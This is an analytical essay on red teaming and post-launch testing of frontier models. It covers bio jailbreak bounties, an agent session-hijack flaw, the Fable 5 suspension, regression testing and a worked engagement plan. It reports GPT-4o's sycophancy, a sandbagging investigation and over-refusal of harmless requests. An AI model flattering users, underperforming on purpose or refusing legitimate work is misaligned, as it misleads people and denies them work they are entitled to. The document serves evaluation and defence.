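A standing programme continues from one launch to the next. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, in a programme covering both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety*, a summary of OpenAI's own account, the two organisations met roughly weekly and the institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI built special test configurations in response to the institute's findings.

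CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released system. It found two previously unknown flaws that, under some conditions, could let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack it demonstrated worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, which would have been much harder if CAISI and OpenAI had first needed to negotiate a contract.

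Automated attacks are useful after launch mainly because a developer can run them after every change. Suppose software replays 200 old attacks each night, and the number that succeed rises from none to 12 the night after someone adjusts a classifier. The developer then knows which change to reverse. OpenAI promised to run automated red teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 is in use.

Outside researchers can choose their own questions and test what customers get. Within days of Fable 5's launch, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass some of its safeguards, and the consequences went well beyond a software fix.

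### Bug bounties for universal jailbreaks

A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws under agreed rules. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main bounties for jailbreaks concern biology. Accepted applicants receive a set of dangerous questions from the developer and try to find one method that gets the model to answer them all.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) started testing in September 2025, after GPT-5 went on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April 2026 and covered the model only in the Codex desktop app. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned these separate rounds into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward. Anthropic already had a continuous programme, which its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes.

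| Programme | Target | Challenge | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000, or $10,000 for using several prompts |
| OpenAI, April to July 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | Five biological questions | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI, ongoing since July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later frontier models | A fixed biological challenge | $50,000 |
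| Anthropic, ongoing | The latest model with its current classifiers | A confidential set of biological questions | $35,000 |

The size of the reward affects who takes part. Suppose a skilled attacker values their time at 200 dollars an hour, expects to need 50 hours, and thinks they have a 30% chance of winning. The attempt would cost them 10,000 dollars' worth of time. A 25,000-dollar prize is worth 7,500 dollars to them on average, and a 50,000-dollar prize is worth 15,000. Doubling the reward could therefore attract people for whom the smaller prize wasn't worth the time.

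The results of bounty programs are harder to judge than the rewards. OpenAI didn't say in its July announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes, and Anthropic calls its earlier bounties successful without giving figures. An unclaimed prize is good evidence of strong safeguards if 100 experts tried for weeks, but almost no evidence if five people tried for an evening. Developers could easily fix this by publishing the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of awards.

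Participants in Anthropic's programme may not disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. This protects other companies' models from the same attack, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how serious the findings were.

Anthropic gives participants free access to the model and classifiers it currently sells, so they test the latest version as it changes. It has sometimes run separate rounds on classifiers before deploying them, including one described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. After the Fable 5 dispute, it also invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks, which the biology questions would not have uncovered.

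### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It now flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update was one of a series of routine changes to the model's personality and helpfulness, and had gone through the company's normal review.

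OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened at each stage.

| Check before launch | What it found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills, personality and usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on use by expert staff | Some said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy |
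| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, despite the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. It believes that several changes that looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

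The user trial was almost bound to miss the model's flattery, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then judged it partly by the same kind of rating. A flattering model should do well on such a test. A trial is an independent check only if it measures something the training didn't reward, such as whether the model corrects a user who is wrong.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched the early signs over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Testers told to look for flattery would probably have found it quickly, since ordinary use exposed it within days.

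OpenAI then changed its process in several ways:

- It added tests for sycophancy to the checks before deployment.
- It promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the only evidence is staff judgement and the user trial looks good.
- It planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers give direct feedback before some launches.
- It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

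The promise about staff judgement is probably the most valuable of these, because the new sycophancy tests will catch only sycophancy. But it is also the easiest to neglect, since a manager with good test results and a launch date can still dismiss the experts' doubts as too vague.

### Which updates need a new test

Developers' safety frameworks cover new frontier models in much more detail than updates like this one. Anthropic and OpenAI also define their triggers differently.

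| Document | What calls for a new assessment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | How large a gain is significant |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | New data can reopen an earlier assessment, and automated tests help to cover frequent updates | How much new data is enough |
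| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Assessment before deployment, and possibly during development and after release | When assessment after release becomes necessary |

Anthropic's rule requires it to publish an analysis of the new model's risks. Comparing a new model with the models already analysed, instead of with the previous release, helps catch gradual change. Five updates that each raise some measure of ability by 5% raise it by 28% in total (1.05^5), although no single step looks significant.

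Anthropic's trigger depends on the model's ability, so it would miss an update that leaves the model equally skilled but more willing to help with dangerous requests. Anthropic can choose to publish an analysis in such cases, and its other tests may catch the change, but the rule doesn't require it to check.

OpenAI's triggers are broader but vaguer. New data can lead to a fresh assessment under its Preparedness Framework, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, which leaves the decision to the company. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits it to publishing findings with each frontier release, but it's unclear whether that includes smaller updates. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. If OpenAI published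 these conditions, they could serve as precise triggers for each model. In August 2026 the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

None of these rules is designed for a problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI's governance framework, for instance, concerns risks of severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. A developer therefore needs a separate rule for ordinary updates, and a sensible one would depend on which part of the system has changed.

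| Change | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New base model, or a large jump in ability | Full | Little of the old evidence still applies |
| Further post-training of the released model | Partial: samples of ability, safeguards and behaviour, then a full test if any result moves past a limit set in advance | Training can change all three |
| New tools, longer sessions or subagents | Ability and safeguards with the new feature | The weights are the same, but the model can do more |
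| Looser classifier or new system prompt | Safeguards and behaviour | The model's underlying ability hasn't changed |
| Stricter classifier | Old attacks and a sample of harmless requests | The main risk is blocking legitimate work |
| New price or page layout | None | Nothing that affects the model's answers has changed |

Small updates can add up, so it would be safest to run a full test after a fixed period, perhaps six months, even if no single update has triggered one.

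### Regression testing and its blind spot

Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change to check that nothing has got worse. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI re-ran the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure the new model resisted them. OpenAI didn't say how many it re-ran.

Adding newly discovered jailbreaks to regression tests makes the tests more thorough and can help protect later models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how the company reproduces a new jailbreak, assesses it, repairs the safeguards, and adds the attack to its regular tests.

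Regression tests cover only failures that somebody has already found. Between the rounds of UK AISI's attacks on GPT-5.6, the model could have passed a regression test covering every known jailbreak and still fallen to a new one within hours. Nobody had added a regression test for sycophancy to GPT-4o's tests.

A regression test can also become too easy. Developers often train models on attacks that worked, so a model may learn to recognise those examples without learning to resist similar ones. Suppose a developer has 40 old attacks, trains the next model on 30 of them and holds back the other ten. If all 30 now fail but four of the ten still work, the training has mostly taught the model to recognise specific attacks, which a test using only the 30 would have missed.

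Exact replays have a similar weakness, since an old attack may fail only because its wording no longer suits the new model. Giving an attacker an hour to adapt each old attack is a better test. A report should list exact replays, adapted attacks and new attacks separately.

Regression tests should include harmless requests as well. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe answers to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%, but the share of harmless biology questions it answered without refusing rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. That may be a reasonable trade-off, especially with classifiers as an additional safeguard, but a developer needs both measurements to judge it.

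### Staged release

A developer can reduce the harm from an undiscovered flaw by releasing a model to a few people first. Suppose a flaw appears in one conversation in 100,000, the model would have ten million conversations a day at full release, and the developer recognises the problem after ten cases. If withdrawing the model then takes another day, as it did with GPT-4o, a full release would produce about 100 more cases during that day. A limited release would produce fewer, in proportion to its number of conversations.

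| | Full release | Release to 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 100 | 1 |
| Time until the developer recognises the flaw | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| Further cases while withdrawing the model | 100 | 1 |
| Total cases | 110 | 11 |

Staged release avoids 99 cases here but takes much longer to reveal the flaw, so a one-week preview would probably end too early. This example assumes that the first users are typical, but they often aren't.

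OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows how much the choice of users matters. On 26 June 2026 it offered the models only to a small group of trusted partners. The US government had asked for this limit after seeing the company's plans and the models' abilities. OpenAI shared the participants' names with the government, and The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step towards a wider release but argued that it shouldn't become the default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

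OpenAI still used the preview to test whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could do their normal work. Outside experts continued attacking the model during the preview, and by 9 July it was broadly available. Giving approved partners access is a good way to discover that safeguards block too much, but a poor way to discover criminal misuse, because the people most likely to attempt it aren't invited. The expert attacks were therefore probably more informative about misuse than the partners' use.

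When OpenAI launched Astra in September, it made the model widely available but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber functions. It planned to expand access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5, by contrast, became unavailable after its general release. On 12 June 2026, three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

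According to Anthropic, the government's letter cited national security but didn't give details of the concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the suspension order came after officials learned of the Amazon researchers' report. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. This account of the specific cause comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose from the suspension.

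Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the findings. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak with no unique benefit to attackers shouldn't be enough to recall a commercial model, since that standard would stop nearly all new releases. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the report and said Anthropic wasn't paying her, told The Atlantic that the model was working as intended for defence, according to an excerpt that Willison (2026) reproduced.

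Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. According to the company, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the finding didn't justify a recall. But the government had no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one, and no published rule for when to act. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond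 existing tools gets the lowest rating, regardless of its other scores.

The Amazon finding would probably get that rating, given Anthropic's tests. The rating makes sense, but Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which it argued that the finding was minor, so an independent party should score real cases before governments rely on the scale. Developers would also need to re-score unrepaired jailbreaks after each update, because a jailbreak that is harmless on today's model could become serious when the model behind the same safeguards improves.

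### Monitoring after exposure

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to do some of this work. They must monitor models after release for signs that a risk has become unacceptable, and the Code lists bug bounties and user feedback among the suitable methods. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for comparably safe models applies here too. Unlike a bounty, this access lets outsiders measure what a model can do as well as test its safeguards.

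Red teaming after launch finds flaws only once the public has been exposed to them. People were already using ChatGPT Agent when CAISI found flaws in it, and GPT-4o's sycophancy reached hundreds of millions of people before OpenAI withdrew the update. A developer that relies on later fixes may also be tempted to shorten testing before launch.

The usual reply is that some problems appear only in ordinary use, so ending post-launch testing would only prolong users' exposure to them. This is convincing for problems that developers can reverse. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within about a day, and CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent shortened the time that customers were at risk.

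The case for relying on detection and fixes after launch is much weaker for harm that nobody can undo, such as the spread of biological instructions or open weights. Detection also misses some cases. On a deliberately difficult set of high-risk cases, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of those in biology and 80.6% of those in cybersecurity. For irreversible harms, developers should run the expensive tests before launch and use post-launch work to check that the results still hold.

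## A worked engagement plan and its scope statement

Tests for irreversible harm belong before launch, so they have to fit into whatever time is left. Suppose a developer will release a new coding agent in 30 working days. The model is a large jump in ability, and customers will run it with a terminal, a browser and memory between sessions. The developer hires two outside teams, a security firm and a non-profit that studies how AI agents behave. Each team has two people, and the contract pays for 400 expert hours in total. (The developer, the teams and all their numbers are invented.)

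Both teams share one interface, which the developer caps at 200 million tokens a day. The cap hardly matters for ordinary questions, because 30,000 of them, at 2,000 tokens per question and answer, use less than a third of one day's allowance. Agents use far more tokens. If each attempt at a hacking task may take 5 million, the teams can make 40 attempts a day, and 300 attempts take seven and a half days.

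### Thirty days and 400 hours

| Days | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Connecting software, reading the developer's documents, checking the configuration and the isolation | 40 |
| 3–4 | Free exploration, before the teams see the developer's priorities | 30 |
| 5–14 | Measuring ability with safeguards off | 110 |
| 5–16 | Looking for risks that aren't on the developer's list | 50 |
| 9–16 | Attacking the production configuration | 80 |
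| 17–21 | Repairs by the developer | 0 |
| 22–25 | Re-testing the release candidate | 60 |
| 26–27 | Reporting | 30 |
| 28–30 | Reserve, in case the re-test finds something serious | 0 |

Ability gets the largest share because a low score would make most of the other work less urgent, and because too little effort here can easily produce a false negative. Reading 300 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 50 of the 110 hours. The other 60 go to the tools and main scaffold (25 hours), a second scaffold (15) and a variant that the testers train on their own examples (20).

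The attacks on the safeguards start four days after the ability tests because the attackers need to know which tasks the model can do. Otherwise, when a jailbroken model fails at a task, they can't tell whether a safeguard held or the model lacked the skill.

Re-testing gets 60 hours because the 80 hours of earlier attacks are weak evidence about the product once the developer has changed its safeguards. Replaying old attacks and repeating a sample of the ability tests takes 15 hours, which leaves 45 for new attacks. If those 45 hours produce no universal jailbreak, the 3/*n* rule means the true rate could still be as high as one every 15 hours. That is a modest claim for a 400-hour engagement, and moving hours from the re-test to the earlier attacks would weaken it.

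### How one choice limits another

Free exploration and the search for unlisted risks take 80 hours, a fifth of the budget. With a narrow brief, the developer could spend those hours on the safeguards instead, doubling the time testers have to attack them before the repairs. It would learn more about the dangers on its list but have almost no chance of learning about any others. That would be a poor trade, because this model is so much stronger than the last that the list is probably out of date.

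The date of the release candidate matters just as much. If the developer finishes it on day 21, the re-test and the report end on day 27, with three days in reserve. If training runs until day 24, the reserve is gone, and after a serious finding the developer must delay the launch or release the model with a known flaw. Finishing much earlier doesn't help, because the developer would have to build the candidate before the teams had finished looking for flaws.

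Charnock and colleagues discuss similar links between access to the model, information about it and time. They say that detailed information is worth less in a short window, because testers can't get through it, but also that richer information can partly make up for a short window. These points seem to conflict, but they can both be true if they apply to different kinds of information. A two-page list of known weaknesses saves testers days of work, while 300 pages of internal reports take days to read.

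They also suggest that a developer worried about disclosing trade secrets could offer deeper access to the model instead. The invented developer does this by letting the teams train the model on their own examples, though it won't describe its training data in detail. This access doesn't fully make up for the missing description, because training can bring out a skill only if the testers think to look for it, and they might have learned where to look from a detailed description.

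The teams don't ask for activations or gradients, because neither team has used them to find a hidden behaviour before. Testers typically need more time to make use of additional access. In UK AISI's sandbagging game, investigators spent 160 hours with the models' weights and had little success. That would be 40% of this time budget over 30 days and most of it over seven.

### The same engagement in seven days

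Now suppose a competitor announces a similar product, and the developer cuts the engagement to seven working days. Charnock and colleagues assume that a team stays the same size however long the window is, so a shorter window also means fewer expert hours. Four people working eight hours a day for seven days can supply at most 224 hours. The token allowance falls to 1.4 billion, less than the 300 agent attempts alone would need.

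| Work | Hours in 30 days | Hours in 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up and checks | 40 | 20 |
| Ability, safeguards off | 110 | 50 |
| Attacks on the production configuration | 80 | 50 |
| Free exploration and unlisted risks | 80 | 44 |
| Re-testing | 60 | 36 |
| Reporting | 30 | 24 |
| **Total** | **400** | **224** |

The tuned variant and the second scaffold are cut first. They take the most resources of any way to raise an ability score, and cutting them does little harm if the report states that the score is a lower bound. Half the agent attempts are also cut, which leaves half as much to read. The teams connect their software to the previous model before the window opens, which halves set-up time.

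The shortened plan must keep the configuration check, or the team might spend the week testing the wrong model. It must also keep the safeguards-off test, or the team couldn't tell whether a clean result meant that the model was harmless or that its classifiers worked. It must still reserve a fifth of the hours for exploration, since a rushed developer is even less likely to have a complete list of risks. The re-test must stay because the developer now has only a night or two for repairs. That is enough time to adjust a prompt or a classifier but not to retrain the model, and quick changes like these most need checking.

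The short plan's one advantage is that the weights should be final a week before launch, so the teams can test the release candidate from the first day, although the helpful-only variant may still be an older version.

A shorter window doesn't weaken anything the teams find, so the losses are nearly all among the reassuring claims:

- "The model can't do this." The teams can now claim only that it didn't, with one scaffold, no tuning and half the attempts.
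- "The model isn't hiding ability." Nobody has trained it to find out. Even the 30-day plan supports this claim only weakly.
- "The repairs hold." If 24 of the 36 re-test hours go on new attacks and all fail, the upper bound is one universal jailbreak every eight hours, about twice the rate in the long plan.
- "We had time to follow up anything odd." The plan uses every available hour, so each lost day costs 32 of them.

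### The scope statement

Readers need a scope statement to judge any of these claims, because it gives the conditions behind them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they exclude. The guidance puts red teaming outside its scope, but the same advice applies to it. The teams should write the statement before they start and correct it at the end, so that readers can see where the engagement departed from the plan.

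For the 30-day engagement, the final version might look like this.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Versions | Checkpoint 14 and a helpful-only variant of it (days 1–16). Release candidate 2 (days 22–25), which has the same weights, system prompt and classifier thresholds as the product at launch. |
| Safeguards | Off for ability tests. On for attacks and for the re-test, except that the developer suspended account bans throughout. |
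| Access | Prompts, outputs and the raw chain of thought, plus training on the testers' own data. No token probabilities, activations, gradients or classifier scores. |
| Days and hours | 25 working days of access, one of which the teams lost to a fault on the developer's side. 386 expert hours of a planned 400, with 58 on the release candidate. |
| Limits | 200 million tokens a day, shared by both teams. 5 million tokens per agent attempt. Of 300 attempts, 9 stopped at the limit, and the teams counted them as failures. |
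| Tools | Terminal, browser and memory, in the developer's own scaffold and one other. No subagents, although customers will have them. |
| Priorities | The developer chose cyberattacks and sabotage by agents. Both teams explored for two days before they saw this list and spent a fifth of their hours outside it. |
| Not tested | Biological and chemical misuse, persuasion, languages other than English, sessions longer than eight hours, and the security of the weights. |
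| Review | The developer read the draft for confidential information and removed one passage, on classifier thresholds. It could not change the conclusions. It paid both teams a fixed fee. |

The scope statement fits on one page and contains nothing that would help an attacker. Its most useful entries show the limits of the testing. For example, customers will have subagents and the testers didn't, so readers can discount the ability scores accordingly. The 58 hours spent on the release candidate better indicate how much evidence there is about the product than the headline total of 386 hours.

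### What published standards would add

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard for developers' published model reports, including system cards. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test addresses, how the test works, how testers elicited the model's ability, its scores, a human or other baseline, and what the developer concluded. Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing. Only information in the report itself counts, so that readers don't have to collect the evidence from several places. A developer can still get credit for details too sensitive to publish by giving them to an independent party that vouches for them in the report.

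STREAM asks for much of what the invented statement contains, such as the exact versions, the safeguards active during each test, the token limits, and how hard the testers tried to get past the safeguards, for example in hours. It also asks for three things the statement lacks:

- How long the developer had to interpret the results before launch. In the 30-day plan this is five working days after the re-test.
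- Which result would have changed the conclusion, and whether anyone wrote it down beforehand.
- Any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

All three belong in a scope statement. The second is probably the most valuable, because without it a developer can explain away almost any score.

STREAM's first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient for red teaming. None of its 28 criteria addresses who set the testers' priorities, how much time they had for unlisted risks, or who approved their text. STREAM also grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could earn full marks for a candid account of a poor test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) has since applied the standard to three model reports from spring 2025, all of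 which predate STREAM.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers the conditions under which outside evaluators work. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant, and letting them fine-tune any model that users can fine-tune. The 30-day plan would probably do well on time, since it exceeds AEF-1's benchmark of 20 business days, but less well on information, because the developer did not share its training data. The seven-day plan falls far short of the time benchmark.

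The two standards complement each other, as AEF-1 helps an organiser negotiate an engagement and STREAM helps a reader judge the write-up. But five of STREAM's eight authors also worked on AEF-1, so the agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. Several people who worked on both are employed by evaluation organisations, which have an interest in better access.

Another template, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), covers the evaluators' access, computing power, time and money, how they were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest. It also includes "obsolescence criteria", the conditions under which the results stop applying. The invented statement should include these too, and could list the changes after launch that call for a new test, such as a looser classifier.

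### GPT-5.5's system card against the statement

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 would fill in a good part of such a statement. It has much more detail than many developers publish: it identifies the checkpoints, gives the number of expert hours UK AISI took to develop a universal jailbreak, and says that the institute couldn't check the fix.

Three things are missing:

- The result of replaying UK AISI's jailbreak against the launch configuration.
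- SecureBio's results for the released model, which it had not yet tested.
- Enough detail about the single success on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated network attack, to explain the institute's higher count a month later.

STREAM would probably not have caught the first two. It accepts a brief description of how an early checkpoint differs from the released one, and it covers how hard testers tried to get past the safeguards, but not whether the repairs worked. Anyone adapting it for red teaming should add a criterion for re-testing that includes the hours outsiders spent on the final configuration.

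The invented engagement also shouldn't be called an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves that word for rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. It sets out four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditors. Two teams attacking one model for a month don't check the company's claims about its weight security or internal monitoring.

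### Warning signs in someone else's engagement

- The report names a product but no checkpoint, or doesn't compare the tested version with the one on sale.
- The developer cites a test with safeguards on as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability.
- The report gives the length in weeks, with no expert hours and no mention of lost days.
- A result such as "no evidence of harm" comes without the number of attempts, the token limit or the scaffold.
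- Every finding falls under a risk that the developer had already listed.
- The developer has fixed the flaws, but nobody outside has attacked the final configuration.
- The list of things not tested is missing, or so general that it would fit any model.
- Nobody discloses who paid for the work, who approved the text or what they removed.
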